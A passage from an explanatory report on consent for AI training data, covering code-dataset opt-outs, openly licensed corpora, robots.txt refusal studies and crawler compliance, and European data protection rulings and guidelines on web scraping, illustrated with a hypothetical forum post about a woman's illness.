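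Nine people had asked for their code to be removed from BigCode's dataset by the end of October 2022, according to *SantaCoder* (2023). They owned 299 repositories, of which 138 were in the dataset. By the time BigCode prepared the training data for its main model, StarCoder, in early 2023, 44 people had opted out. Requests on GitHub later passed 1,700.

These numbers are tiny beside the millions of repositories in the dataset, but they don't show that the other programmers agreed, because a programmer had to hear about the dataset before they could object. Hughes and colleagues also report on interviews and workshops with 50 people, none of whom wanted to opt out. Most were neutral or positive about the use of their code, but the participants came from research organisations and events about open data, where people are likely to favour sharing. Some of those who did opt out said that BigCode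 should have asked first, or that it was unfair to use their code without paying them.

BigCode could easily remove code from *The Stack*, but this did little about existing copies. Users had downloaded the dataset 50,200 times by May 2023. Its terms required them to switch to the latest version, and BigCode planned to release a new one every three months. But the dataset's changelog shows that version 1.2 applied removal requests made by 9 February 2023, and version 1.3 applied those made before 29 July 2026. Users of this first series therefore went nearly three and a half years without an update, although BigCode released a second series in the meantime.

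Developers went on using the old copies. *EngGPT2*, from March 2026, credits The Stack with "ongoing respect for contributors' opt-out preferences", but its developers trained the model on StarCoderData, a processed copy that reflects only the requests made by February 2023. Opting out in March 2023 therefore had no effect on a model that appeared three years later. The second series had a similar problem. In *Legal issue(s)*, a complaint posted on Hugging Face, arborelia wrote that version 2.1 had dropped their code but that the site was still distributing version 2.0.1, on which BigCode had trained StarCoder2.

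Hughes and colleagues acknowledge a further gap, because other programmers may have copied the code into repositories that the owner does not control.

The opt-in rule no longer applied by the third version, *The Stack v3*, which Hugging Face released in 2026. It includes files for which the software found no licence, as well as permissively licensed ones, so programmers are now in the dataset unless they object. Hugging Face has not masked the full corpus, which is more than 110 terabytes. It warns that the files may contain emails and passwords, and leaves users to remove them. A smaller version for training is masked. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, a report on the release, puts the training sets at roughly 200 billion tokens for the first version, 550 billion for the second and 4.9 trillion for the third.

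Between 2022 and 2026, Hugging Face changed how it treated code with no stated licence. The difficulty of checking doesn't explain the change, because checking had not become harder. Hugging Face still checked every file's licence and excluded code on that basis when its owners had set stricter terms.

### Text under open licences

Ordinary writing carries a licence much less often than code, but Kandpal, Lester and colleagues collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text for *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025). An open licence lets anyone use, change and share a work for any purpose. The 30 sources include scientific papers, old books, court opinions, parliamentary debates, Wikipedia, code, and web pages with suitable Creative Commons licences. The team included Colin Raffel, who had led the work on C4, and Stella Biderman, who had worked on the Pile.

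The Common Pile is roughly five times the size of ROOTS, so a builder can respect copyright and still have a very large corpus. A similar collection, Common Corpus, has about two trillion tokens, a large share of them from old books and newspapers.

An open licence is also some evidence of the writer's wishes, though weaker when a publisher or a website's terms chose the licence, but it is no evidence of the wishes of the people in the text. If Marian Holt's neighbour had posted the news on a blog with a Creative Commons licence, the post would have met the rule. Court opinions also meet it, as they met the Pile's test of authorial consent. The Common Pile's makers masked email addresses and phone numbers when preparing text for training, but this would do little to protect the people named in such a post or opinion.

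The age of a text can protect people's privacy better than its licence does. Most books in the public domain are so old that the people in them are dead, and few of these books could reveal a living person's illness. This protection is a side effect of how long copyright lasts, and it does not extend to recent government records, which can be in the public domain as soon as they are published.

### Refusals applied to older copies

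Two Swiss universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre trained Apertus on ordinary web crawls without requiring a licence. They removed pages from sites that had since told AI crawlers to stay away, including pages copied years before the refusal. *Apertus* (2025) describes models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages.

This helps site owners who allowed a crawler before they could have known about chatbots. It also shows that a developer can act on a late objection without contacting anybody, if the objection comes before training. But it is still an opt-out rule for site owners, and owners whose sites have closed can't object.

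The team also removed some kinds of personal information and changed the training method to reduce memorisation. A model is normally trained to predict every token in a passage, but the team skipped a small share of tokens when training Apertus, so that it would never learn a long passage completely and would tend to make mistakes when reproducing one. This protects the copyright in a novel better than it protects Marian Holt's privacy. Her neighbour's post is only a sentence long, so training might skip none of it, and a model that got a few words wrong could still reveal her illness.

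### The cost in performance

Kocetkov and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of how limiting training data to permissively licensed code affects a model's performance. They trained small models, of 350 million parameters each, on Python code from either all the repositories they had downloaded or only those with permissive licences. Every model processed the same number of tokens. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in two standard programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP, with one attempt and with 100.

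| Training code | HumanEval, 1 attempt | HumanEval, 100 attempts | MBPP, 1 attempt | MBPP, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All licences | 13.1 | 36.7 | 17.4 | 53.6 |
| All licences, near-duplicates removed | 16.6 | 44.0 | 23.0 | 61.0 |
| Permissive only | 11.0 | 27.2 | 11.6 | 45.0 |
| Permissive only, near-duplicates removed | 13.9 | 37.0 | 15.9 | 54.7 |

When near-duplicates were removed from both collections, the model trained on permissive code had about a sixth fewer first-attempt successes on HumanEval, and nearly a third fewer on MBPP, than the model trained on the full collection. But the cleaned permissive code almost matched the full collection with its near-duplicates left in. A developer who had not been removing near-duplicates could therefore have switched to permissive code, cleaned it, and lost little.

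Some of the training files contained the test problems. When Kocetkov and colleagues removed those files and trained again, the gap at 100 HumanEval attempts widened from 7 points to 9.5. They did not repeat the comparison with larger models. BigCode's StarCoder, a 15.5-billion-parameter model trained on permissively licensed code, matched or beat the OpenAI coding model the project had chosen as its target, so the licence restriction did not prevent BigCode from building a competitive model in 2023.

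BLOOM does not show how much performance a model loses when its ordinary text is limited to permitted sources, because so much of ROOTS came from crawls and its text covered so many languages. The Common Pile gives better evidence. Kandpal and colleagues trained two models of 7 billion parameters on it, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. They found them competitive with Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which dated from 2023 and had used similar amounts of computing power. Developers have since moved to far more text. Trinity Large's corpus has 20 trillion tokens, ten times what the second Common Pile model processed. Apertus came closer to that amount and performed about as well as the best models with public training data, but its developers achieved this by accepting text from every site that had not refused.

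The Common Pile models did well on tests of academic knowledge and code, and worse on some tests of everyday common sense, probably because their training data lacked hobby pages, personal blogs and advice to neighbours. People seldom put an open licence on such writing, and it is also where they are most likely to mention somebody like Marian Holt.

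## Website refusals as a substitute for consent, 2023 to 2026

The makers of Apertus could act on refusals because many website owners had recently written them. In August 2023, OpenAI announced that GPTBot, its crawler for training data, would obey robots.txt, the file that lists pages crawlers should not fetch. Google then introduced Google-Extended, a name that owners can add to the same file to keep their pages out of some of Google's AI models without removing them from its search results. Owners could now refuse AI training specifically, at least by companies that had published such a name.

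In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) measured how many websites refused to have their data collected. They studied websites in C4 and two later corpora, RefinedWeb and Dolma, which also draw on Common Crawl. They took the 2,000 domains (roughly, websites) that supplied the most tokens to each corpus, about 3,950 in total after removing overlaps, and added a random 10,000 from the ten million domains that all three corpora share. They tracked robots.txt files and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024, using old copies that the Internet Archive had saved for many of the sites.

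The researchers graded each site's robots.txt rules by strictness, from no file at all, through bans on particular folders, to a ban on the whole site. They counted a site's tokens as restricted if the file barred at least one of seven organisations from the whole site: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. They used software to sort the terms of service by whether they forbade crawling, AI use or both.

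From April 2023 to April 2024, at least 5% of all tokens in the three corpora became restricted, as did at least 25% of tokens from the largest domains. Among the news sites in those domains, the restricted share rose from 3% to nearly 45%. Terms of service were stricter, limiting the use of about half of all tokens, but most crawlers ignore them.

The robots.txt figures overstate how much data any single developer lost, because a site counted as restricted if it banned even one crawler. Among C4's largest domains, sites with 25.9% of the tokens banned OpenAI, 13.3% Anthropic and 4.1% Meta. These differences are weak evidence that owners preferred Meta, since they had to list each crawler by name and many probably knew only the famous ones. About 4.5% of sites banned "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", names that Anthropic did not recognise, but not its actual crawler, ClaudeBot.

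### Popular websites and ordinary ones

Later studies count websites rather than tokens, so their results can't directly update the 5% and 25% figures. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) looked for complete bans on GPTBot among the million sites Chrome users visit most. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) checked 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany for any refusal of AI training. In *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) read the files of 569 startups. These researchers have a commercial interest in the subject because they sell measurements of how visible companies are in AI answers.

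The first two rows of the table give the count of websites from *Consent in Crisis*, for comparison.

| Date | Websites | Share refusing |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | The 2,000 largest domains in a training corpus | 26.5% |
| April 2024 | Random domains found in all three corpora | 3.4% |
| August–September 2025 | The thousand most visited | 25.2% |
| August–September 2025 | The million most visited | 10.6% |
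| October 2026 | 3.4 million sites in five European countries | 1.3% |
| October 2026 | 569 startups | 3.2% |

The figures show that refusing is common among large, popular sites and rare among the rest. The lower figures for 2026 don't show that owners have changed their minds, because the studies define a refusal differently. The European figure is somewhat too low because Lawenda took the list of sites from Common Crawl, which seldom records a site that blocks it. In a random sample of all registered Slovak domains, 4.3% of the sites that responded refused training, compared with 2.9% of those on the Common Crawl list.

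Hosting companies, rather than site owners, wrote many of the refusals. Shoptet, which hosts online shops, writes its customers' robots.txt files and disallows AI training in them by default. About 60% of its Czech and Slovak shops have this rule. The default accounts for 78% of all refusals on the Czech list, and without it the Czech refusal rate would drop from 3.82% to 0.84%. Another host, IdoSell, also blocks AI crawlers by default, and 95% of its Polish shops block them. When owners must turn on the refusal themselves, as with the hosting company Squarespace or the network company Cloudflare, at most 2.1% have done so.

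Shopkeepers who use Shoptet are unlikely to object to AI training thirty times as often as Cloudflare's customers, so most of this gap must come from the default setting. Lawenda calls such a default "delegated consent". After grouping nearly identical files, he found that in each of the five countries, at most 0.44% of sites had a refusal apparently written for that site alone.

### Refusals that a robots.txt check misses

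People also state their wishes in places that crawlers don't check. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* examined a sample of CommonPool, the image dataset in which Hong and colleagues found résumés and children's faces. Of 47.7 million images with English captions, 1.22 million had a copyright notice in the caption, the image itself or the file's metadata. In the full dataset, that would be about 122 million images. Hardly any had the notice in more than one place, and searching the captions alone would have found only 8% of the images with notices.

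Watermarks are more common and harder to find. The team checked 955 images by eye and found watermarks on 106, or 11%. The best of the four detection programs they tried missed two in five watermarks, and about half the images it flagged had none. The team also read the terms of service for the 50 domains that supplied the most images. About 60% of the images from these domains came from hosts that prohibit scraping, nearly always in general language that does not mention AI.

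Photographers who attach a copyright notice claim ownership without refusing training, and some might agree to it if asked. The 122 million is therefore a better estimate of how many images had an owner the makers could have looked for than of how many had an owner who objected.

Two features of CommonPool make even a written refusal easy to miss. The software that fetches the images for users does not identify itself as GPTBot, so banning GPTBot by name does not block it. The dataset also lists the address of each image but not the address of the page that displayed it. The image is often on a storage service such as Amazon's, whose terms do not show what the page's owner wanted.

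### Whether crawlers obey

*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) reported that seven large crawlers, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Common Crawl's CCBot, respected robots.txt on its test sites. Bytespider, from the Chinese company ByteDance, fetched the file but ignored it. Of 23 crawlers that smaller companies had built for AI assistants, 20 never fetched the file.

A larger test gave less reassuring results. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) put increasingly strict robots.txt files on a busy website at their university, each for two weeks. One file limited most crawlers to a single folder, and the last banned them from every page. The table gives the share of each crawler's requests that followed the rules.

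| Crawler | Company | Company promises to obey | One folder allowed | Total ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 30.5% | 100% |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 44.4% | 4.3% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 90.0% | 20.2% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 0% | 2.8% |

The results come from one site and rely on the names crawlers gave for themselves. Kim and colleagues found signs that some of the rule-breakers were impostors using a well-known crawler's name, which might explain why Applebot complied so poorly here after obeying in the earlier test. Some crawlers also reread robots.txt so rarely that they could break a new rule for days. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose training crawlers site owners ban most often, obeyed a complete ban in both tests.

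A page can end up in training data even when AI crawlers obey the site's ban. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) points out that robots.txt stops only direct scraping, and a developer can get the same page from someone else who copied it. Common Crawl is the obvious source of such copies. Among the sites in Lawenda's study that banned AI crawlers by name, only 18% in Hungary and 53% in Poland also banned Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot. The rest could block GPTBot and still have their pages reach a pretraining corpus through Common Crawl.

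Chatbots also look up pages while answering questions, and website refusals work poorly against this use. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, built 20 websites that gave each visiting crawler different invented details, such as a different home town for the same person. They then asked 18 chatbots about the sites and traced each answer to the crawler that had received those details. Many chatbots repeated details that only a search engine's crawler had received, and some used crawlers disguised as ordinary browsers. Once a page was indexed, blocking crawlers or even taking the site offline did little to keep it out of the answers. The experiment did not examine training, but someone who wants a page forgotten may not care whether a chatbot learned it in training or looked it up.

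### Preferences, licences and prices

Longpre and colleagues argued that website owners should be able to state which uses they accept instead of having to name every crawler. Cloudflare took this approach in 2025 with Content Signals, a line in robots.txt such as "search=yes, ai-train=no". Shoptet uses the same format, and 4.6% of the startups had a line of this kind.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing a common vocabulary for stating preferences about AI use of content. The August 2026 draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), defines two uses, which are training a model that generates content and search that directs people to the original page. An owner can allow or disallow each. If an owner states no preference about a use, the preference is "unknown", and if two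 statements conflict, the stricter one applies.

Progress has been slow. The IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page gives August 2026 as the group's target date for a proposed standard, but that month's draft still carried a warning that its contents did not reflect consensus. The main difficulty is search. Minutes of an IETF meeting in March 2026 record a worry that sites opting out of training will disappear from search results, and a remark that "essentially all search now has AI under the covers". The August draft does not count AI summaries as search or give them a separate category. It also lets developers decide whether to follow a preference.

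Other proposals add licence terms or payment. *terms.txt* (2026) argues that robots.txt is being "asked to do the work of a licensing system", and proposes a protocol for consent and payment. In July 2025, Cloudflare began testing a service that lets a site charge crawlers for each page. In September 2025, a group of publishers and technology companies launched Really Simple Licensing, a format for attaching licence terms to a site. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde admitted OpenAI's crawlers in their robots.txt files while banning others, and they attribute such exceptions to licensing agreements.

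These newspapers evidently objected only to training without an agreement. That is a legitimate position for a rights holder, but a website's owner may withdraw a refusal for a fee, which is a reason not to read the refusal as a defence of the people who write for the site or appear on it.

### Whether a site can consent for other people

Suppose the company running Marian Holt's neighbourhood forum bans every AI crawler. The ban protects her, although the company doesn't know who she is. If the company later signs a licence with an AI developer, the protection ends, and nobody needs to tell her or the neighbour who wrote the post.

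Longpre and colleagues estimate that websites made up mainly of users' contributions, like the forum, supply 28% of the tokens in C4, 37% in Dolma and 40% in RefinedWeb, though with wide margins of error. They call site administrators "imperfect proxies" for copyright holders. On a Shoptet shop, customers who write reviews are two steps removed from the choice of setting, because the platform made it and the shopkeeper left it unchanged.

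A website can sometimes refuse on a writer's behalf if the writer has agreed to this. European copyright law allows companies to copy accessible works for data mining unless the rights holder has reserved that use, by machine-readable means if the work is online. In a German case about an image dataset, the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg accepted in December 2025 that an image agency's reservation counted as the photographer's because the agency was acting under a contract. The case then went to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which had not ruled by October 2026, according to Lawenda. A forum might similarly argue that its users had authorised it to refuse for them, but that argument cannot cover Marian Holt, who has no contract with the forum.

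A site's silence about AI crawlers is even weaker evidence of consent than explicit permission. Of the 569 startups, 82% named no AI crawler in their robots.txt files. Some surely want AI systems to read their marketing pages and others may never have thought about it, but their files look the same. Longpre and colleagues do not claim that a missing restriction implies consent, and the IETF draft does not specify what a developer should do when a preference is "unknown". A developer who takes the page anyway is in effect treating silence as consent. An incomplete refusal can also fail. In 2024, a court in Amsterdam found a robots.txt file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers.

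A refusal also comes too late for existing copies. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's sample of FineWeb-Edu, a popular training corpus of educational web pages, over 20% of the tokens that Common Crawl had collected before 2024 came from sites that by August 2025 barred Common Crawl from those same pages. About 314,000 of the CommonPool images in *How Do Data Owners Say No?* came from hosts that now ban CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, completely, probably because they added the ban after the crawl. Anyone who downloads either dataset today gets a list or a copy that does not reflect these later refusals. Developers can check old pages against new refusals, as the Apertus team did, but most owners cannot find out whether a developer has done so.

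Website owners who refuse training may risk losing search traffic. Companies that use separate crawler names for search and training have reduced this problem, and 15 of the 18 startups that blocked a training crawler left the main AI search crawlers unblocked. But owners still have to trust the companies to keep the two uses separate. Small shops that depend on search traffic have good reason to block nothing, so their choice may reflect only a fear of losing that traffic rather than consent to training.

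### What blocking costs researchers and archives

The opposite worry is that websites refuse too broadly. Some owners who want to stop AI companies ban every crawler, and others ban Common Crawl and the Internet Archive so that nobody can take training data from those archives. Of the domains that banned any of the organisations Longpre and colleagues tracked, 32% also banned the Internet Archive. Such bans also affect people who don't train commercial chatbots. Historians and journalists use the Internet Archive to find pages that have since changed or vanished, and more than 10,000 research articles reportedly cite Common Crawl.

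Refusals change which sites remain available for training, as well as how many. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55% of news outlets rated "high" for factual reporting blocked GPTBot, compared with 4% of those rated "low". *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found a similar gap. According to Lawenda's summary, 60% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file barred at least one AI crawler, but only 9% of misinformation sites did. If a developer obeys every refusal, its model may therefore learn about current events from less reliable sources.

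So far there is little sign of a general decline in quality. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti scored samples of FineWeb, the larger corpus from which FineWeb-Edu comes, and found that the educational share rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards. But highly factual news fell from 0.46% of tokens in the 2020 release to 0.26% in the 2025 release, though changes in what Common Crawl collected could also have contributed.

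The strongest complaint is that refusals favour some developers over others. A company that copied the web before 2023 still has pages that a newcomer may not fetch, and a rich company can buy licences that a university cannot. If refusals apply only to new crawls, each one slightly increases the value of the old copies. But that is at least as good a reason to apply refusals to old copies as to ignore them. If every developer had to apply them to old copies, as the Apertus team did, the companies that crawled first would lose most of their advantage over newcomers.

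That would not help archives, which need a different exception. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting website owners permit non-commercial research while refusing commercial training, and they note that some reasons for restricting access may not outweigh the public's interest in studying the web. The distinction is sensible but hard to maintain once a dataset is public. Companies have trained commercial models on both Common Crawl and the Pile. To regain owners' trust, an archive would probably have to control who could download its copies, as the makers of the British National Corpus did.

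## Data protection regulators on training without consent, 2023 to 2026

European law gives Marian Holt a claim even though she has no website on which to refuse crawlers and no copyright in her neighbour's post. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, protects the person the information is about, regardless of who wrote it. A company that copies her name, house number and illness into a training set is processing her personal data, even if nobody at the company reads the post.

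A company does not necessarily need a person's consent to train a model on their data. The GDPR requires any one of six legal grounds for using personal data: consent, a contract with the person, a legal duty, the protection of someone's life, a public task, or a legitimate interest of the company or someone else. The other grounds exist because asking for consent would often defeat the purpose. A bank can't ask suspected fraudsters for permission to investigate them, and a search engine could hardly operate if everyone named on the web had to agree. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which national regulators issue joint guidance, finished its general advice on legitimate interest, *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), on 10 November 2026. The guidelines do not rank the six grounds. Under them, companies should not treat legitimate interest as a last resort or choose it automatically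 because it looks less demanding.

The European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines on scraping all but rule out consent as a legal basis for web crawls. A developer has no relationship with most of the people on the pages and no realistic way to ask them, according to PPC Land's *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape* (2026). The board also rejected silence as a form of consent, so neither publishing on an open page nor omitting a robots.txt file counts as agreeing to AI training. Developers can still rely on legitimate interest, which does not require consent.

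### Three conditions and one forum post

A company that relies on legitimate interest must meet three conditions and should record its reasoning before it starts. For example, it might want to train a chatbot on a crawl of several million websites, including a neighbourhood forum.

A developer relying on legitimate interests needs an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real at the time. Commercial aims can qualify, and the EDPB has accepted developing a conversational agent as an example. A developer that has not settled on a use can describe its general objective, such as commercial development or scientific research.

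Using personal data must also be necessary, and it isn't if the company could reasonably achieve its aim just as well by less intrusive means. A chatbot benefits from everyday writing like the forum's. The Common Pile's models, which had little of it to learn from, did worse on some tests of common sense. But a chatbot gains nothing from knowing that Marian Holt is ill, because it would learn the same English from an invented name. If software could reliably find and replace such names, the company would have to use it. Software can't yet do this well, which makes the condition easier to meet, because the company can argue that it has no equally effective alternative. The board suggests that a developer may need to avoid scraping "a wide part of the internet" to satisfy this condition at all.

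Finally, the interests and rights of the people in the data must not outweigh the company's interest. The balancing test covers how private the information is, what harm its use could do, whether people can still exercise their rights, and what they could reasonably have expected. For example, the board says users can reasonably expect AI developers to scrape a platform that is open, allows scraping and tells them so, but not one that blocks scrapers and states that nobody may use its users' data for AI.

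Both examples concern people who use the platform. Marian Holt has never read the forum's terms, so they are not evidence of what she expected. The date of the post matters too. The campaign group Privacy International argued in *Large language models and data protection* (August 2024) that indiscriminate scraping fails the test, partly because hardly anyone before 2022 would have expected language-model training. The EDPB takes a different view of more recent posts. The law firm Sidley notes in *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026) that growing public awareness may count in a developer's favour, though not for every purpose. This is somewhat circular, since people mostly became aware of scraping because companies were already doing it.

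The company can strengthen its case with safeguards, such as leaving out sensitive sources or reducing what the model memorises. With enough safeguards, a crawl of ordinary posts about dogs and parking would probably pass.

### Illness, religion and other sensitive data

A stricter rule applies to the post about Marian Holt because it mentions chemotherapy. The GDPR bans the use of data about health, religion, ethnic origin, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other matters unless an exception from a separate list applies. Legitimate interest is not on that list, so a company needs an exception as well as one of the six grounds.

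In 2003, the EU's highest court ruled that even a casual remark can be health data under the law that preceded the GDPR. The case concerned Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish parish worker who had written on a web page that a colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time. A neighbour's post about cancer treatment would more clearly count as health data.

A developer might try to rely on two of the exceptions. One is explicit consent, which nobody has asked Marian Holt for. The other covers information that the person has "manifestly made public". A developer could make a good argument for that exception if she had announced her illness on the forum herself, but a neighbour cannot waive her protection by posting about her.

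A strict reading of the ban would make almost any general crawl unlawful, because a large crawl is bound to contain texts about named people's illnesses and no software can find them all in advance. The EDPB looked for a way to avoid this result in *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment about search engines. The court held that the ban applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", because the engine indexes pages that other people wrote.

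The board thinks similar reasoning may cover sensitive data that a scraper collects by accident. For it to apply, according to the law firms Pinsent Masons and Sidley, the scraping must resemble what a search engine does, the developer must not be seeking sensitive data, and it must be difficult or impossible to tell beforehand whether the pages contain any. The developer must also take precautions throughout. It should filter before collecting, delete any sensitive data it later finds or people report, test whether outsiders can extract such data from the model, and keep checking the model's answers after release.

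*Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), published on the law firm Squire Patton Boggs's blog Privacy World, identifies a weakness in the comparison. The court could be flexible with search engines because they can undo the harm to one person by removing a result, and that person can check that it has gone. A developer can't do the same with a trained model. This seems right about models, but the maker of a corpus can delete the forum page on request and prove it, so the comparison works reasonably well until training begins.

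### Italy's case against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order temporarily barring OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy. In the order, the Garante also questioned whether OpenAI had any legal basis for training on personal data.

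On 11 April, the Garante set out what OpenAI had to do before ChatGPT could return. Chiara (2025) lists a published privacy policy among the conditions. The Garante also told OpenAI to base training on consent or legitimate interest, not on its contract with users, and to let people object even if they had never used ChatGPT. These last two conditions matter for somebody like Marian Holt, who has no contract with OpenAI. ChatGPT came back at the end of April.

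After another year and a half of investigation, Garante Privacy fined OpenAI €15 million in *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online. Several of the breaches had nothing to do with training, including a failure to report the fault and the lack of age checks. On training, the Garante found that OpenAI had not shown that it had identified a legal ground before it started, but left open whether such a ground could exist. A company that had written down a careful legitimate-interest assessment in 2021 might have done the same training and avoided this charge.

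No court has examined even the narrower finding. On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because the Garante had lost the power to make it. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in the European Union answers mainly to the regulator of the country where that base is. OpenAI had no such base when it launched ChatGPT, so every national regulator could act. On 15 February 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary and became its lead regulator, nearly nine months before the Garante decided the case.

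The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before Ireland became the lead regulator, and it had sent Ireland its file on the one it considered ongoing. The court rejected this distinction, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion that a case moves to the new lead regulator if the change happens before a final decision. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave ten reasons for annulling the fine and that the judge accepted the first without ruling on the rest. Other national regulators had already passed their OpenAI files to the Irish regulator.

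Legal scholars argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* that the ruling may have left no regulator with authority over the breaches at the launch, because Ireland's authority comes from OpenAI's presence there, which began later. They point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that a dozen European authorities are investigating separately because it has no European base. If DeepSeek opened one shortly before the first fine, it could in theory end all of those cases, even if its new lead regulator had no power over what had happened earlier. The Rome court assumed that Ireland would take over, and only the European Court of Justice can settle which view is right.

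### Whether a trained model contains personal data

Marian Holt's rights after training depend on whether the finished model contains personal data. If it does not, the GDPR does not apply to the model, and she can ask only for the deletion of the page in the corpus. In July 2024, the Hamburg regulator argued that language models store no personal data, because their parameters record statistical relations between fragments of words. The Irish regulator asked the EDPB for a common position.

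The board answered in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. It rejected any general assumption that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. Regulators should judge each model separately, and treat it as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data in the training set from the model or obtain it through queries. In assessing that chance, they should consider every method that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

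Hamburg's argument describes accurately how a model works, but it doesn't settle whether personal information can be extracted from one. A model does not hold a list of sentences, yet researchers have made models reproduce email addresses and phone numbers exactly. The EDPB's test is based on what a model can output, which is what matters to the person concerned, but the word "insignificant" is its weak point. Suppose a model had learned from texts about half a million people's illnesses and would reveal the illnesses of one in 10,000 of those people. The risk to each person would be tiny, but the model would still expose 50 people.

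The opinion also dealt with unlawfully trained models. If such a model still contains personal data, a regulator can fine the company, restrict use of the model or, in a serious case, order the company to erase the model. A second company that wants to use the model should first check how the developer obtained the data. But if the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the unlawful training does not by itself make later use unlawful. This gives developers a strong reason to prevent memorisation. It also means a company could break the law while collecting data and keep most of the benefit.

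### The draft guidelines on web scraping

On 7 July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) as a draft for public comment. The guidelines cover private companies that scrape the web to train generative models, or pay someone else to do it, and companies that train on a dataset someone else has scraped. Under the draft, a developer who downloads a crawl is responsible for its own use of the data and should therefore find out how the original scraper collected it. The board's position on data protection largely matches Common Crawl's terms, which had made users responsible for other people's rights.

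The GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*, counts six steps that the European Data Protection Board recommends taking before collection to meet this requirement, and the draft adds others for later stages. The table lists the main measures and their likely effect on the post about Marian Holt.

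| Stage | Measure | Likely effect on the post |
|---|---|---|
| Before collection | Consider synthetic data instead of personal data | Keeps it out if the developer can do without real forums |
| Before collection | Define precisely what to collect | Keeps it out if the definition omits forums |
| Before collection | Map and list the data to be processed | None directly, but may show that forums contain health data |
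| Before collection | Filter out unneeded categories, such as bank or location data | None |
| Before collection | Exclude types of site that tend to hold sensitive data, such as those mainly for minors | None, though it might exclude a forum for cancer patients |
| Before collection | Exclude sites that oppose scraping through robots.txt, ai.txt or CAPTCHA | Keeps it out if the forum's owner has refused |
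| After collection | Search for fixed formats, such as phone and social security numbers | None |
| After collection | Replace, anonymise or pseudonymise personal data | Hides her name if the software recognises it |
| Training and use | Limit memorisation and filter the model's answers | Makes the model less likely to repeat it |

Most of these measures work on formats or whole websites, but her neighbour's sentence has no unusual format and appears on an unremarkable site. Her best protection is still the forum owner's refusal. The draft gives a refusal made through robots.txt more legal weight than before, though the file still has the same limits.

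Even where a company doesn't need consent, it must normally tell people that it has their data, within a month if it didn't get the data directly from them. The law makes an exception when this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. In one of the board's examples, the exception probably applies to a developer that collects text from many sources over twenty years, about thousands or millions of people, without direct identifiers. In another, a developer that trains on two years of discussion among 5,000 people, and has their full names and email addresses, should write to each of them.

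A typical web crawl falls between these examples, because it concerns millions of people but contains names. Having a person's name doesn't make them reachable, so individual notice is still unrealistic for most of them. But a developer that has left the names in can't simply rely on the first example, which had no direct identifiers.

A developer that uses the exception must still publish a notice, which should list the sources as fully as possible. The board also recommends, but does not require, a searchable list of the domains and page addresses, with the dates of collection. Such a list would help Marian Holt more than most documentation dataset makers have offered so far, because she could look up the forum, open the page and find out whom to contact.

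She could then object. When a company bases its use of personal data on legitimate interest, the GDPR lets people object for reasons that arise from their own situation, and the company must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Wanting to keep cancer treatment private is a very strong reason. Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* notes that companies should also let people opt out before collection. But to opt out, she would have to give her name to a company that may never have come across it, and the company would have to keep her name on a list to filter it out.

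If her objection succeeds, or if the use was unlawful from the start, she can also have the data erased. The developer can delete the post from its corpus, but the board concedes that personal data "cannot be easily deleted" from a finished model. Until deletion methods improve, the developer can only filter the model's answers or leave the post out of the next model.

### Too little, or too much

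The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, told the board in October 2026 that the draft was too lenient. EPIC argued that developers can almost never lawfully use scraped data for training, and that the board should have said so firmly. It also criticised the draft for leaving out data brokers who scrape the web without planning to train a model themselves. The advice on what to exclude applies before collection, so it has the least effect when someone else has already collected the data.

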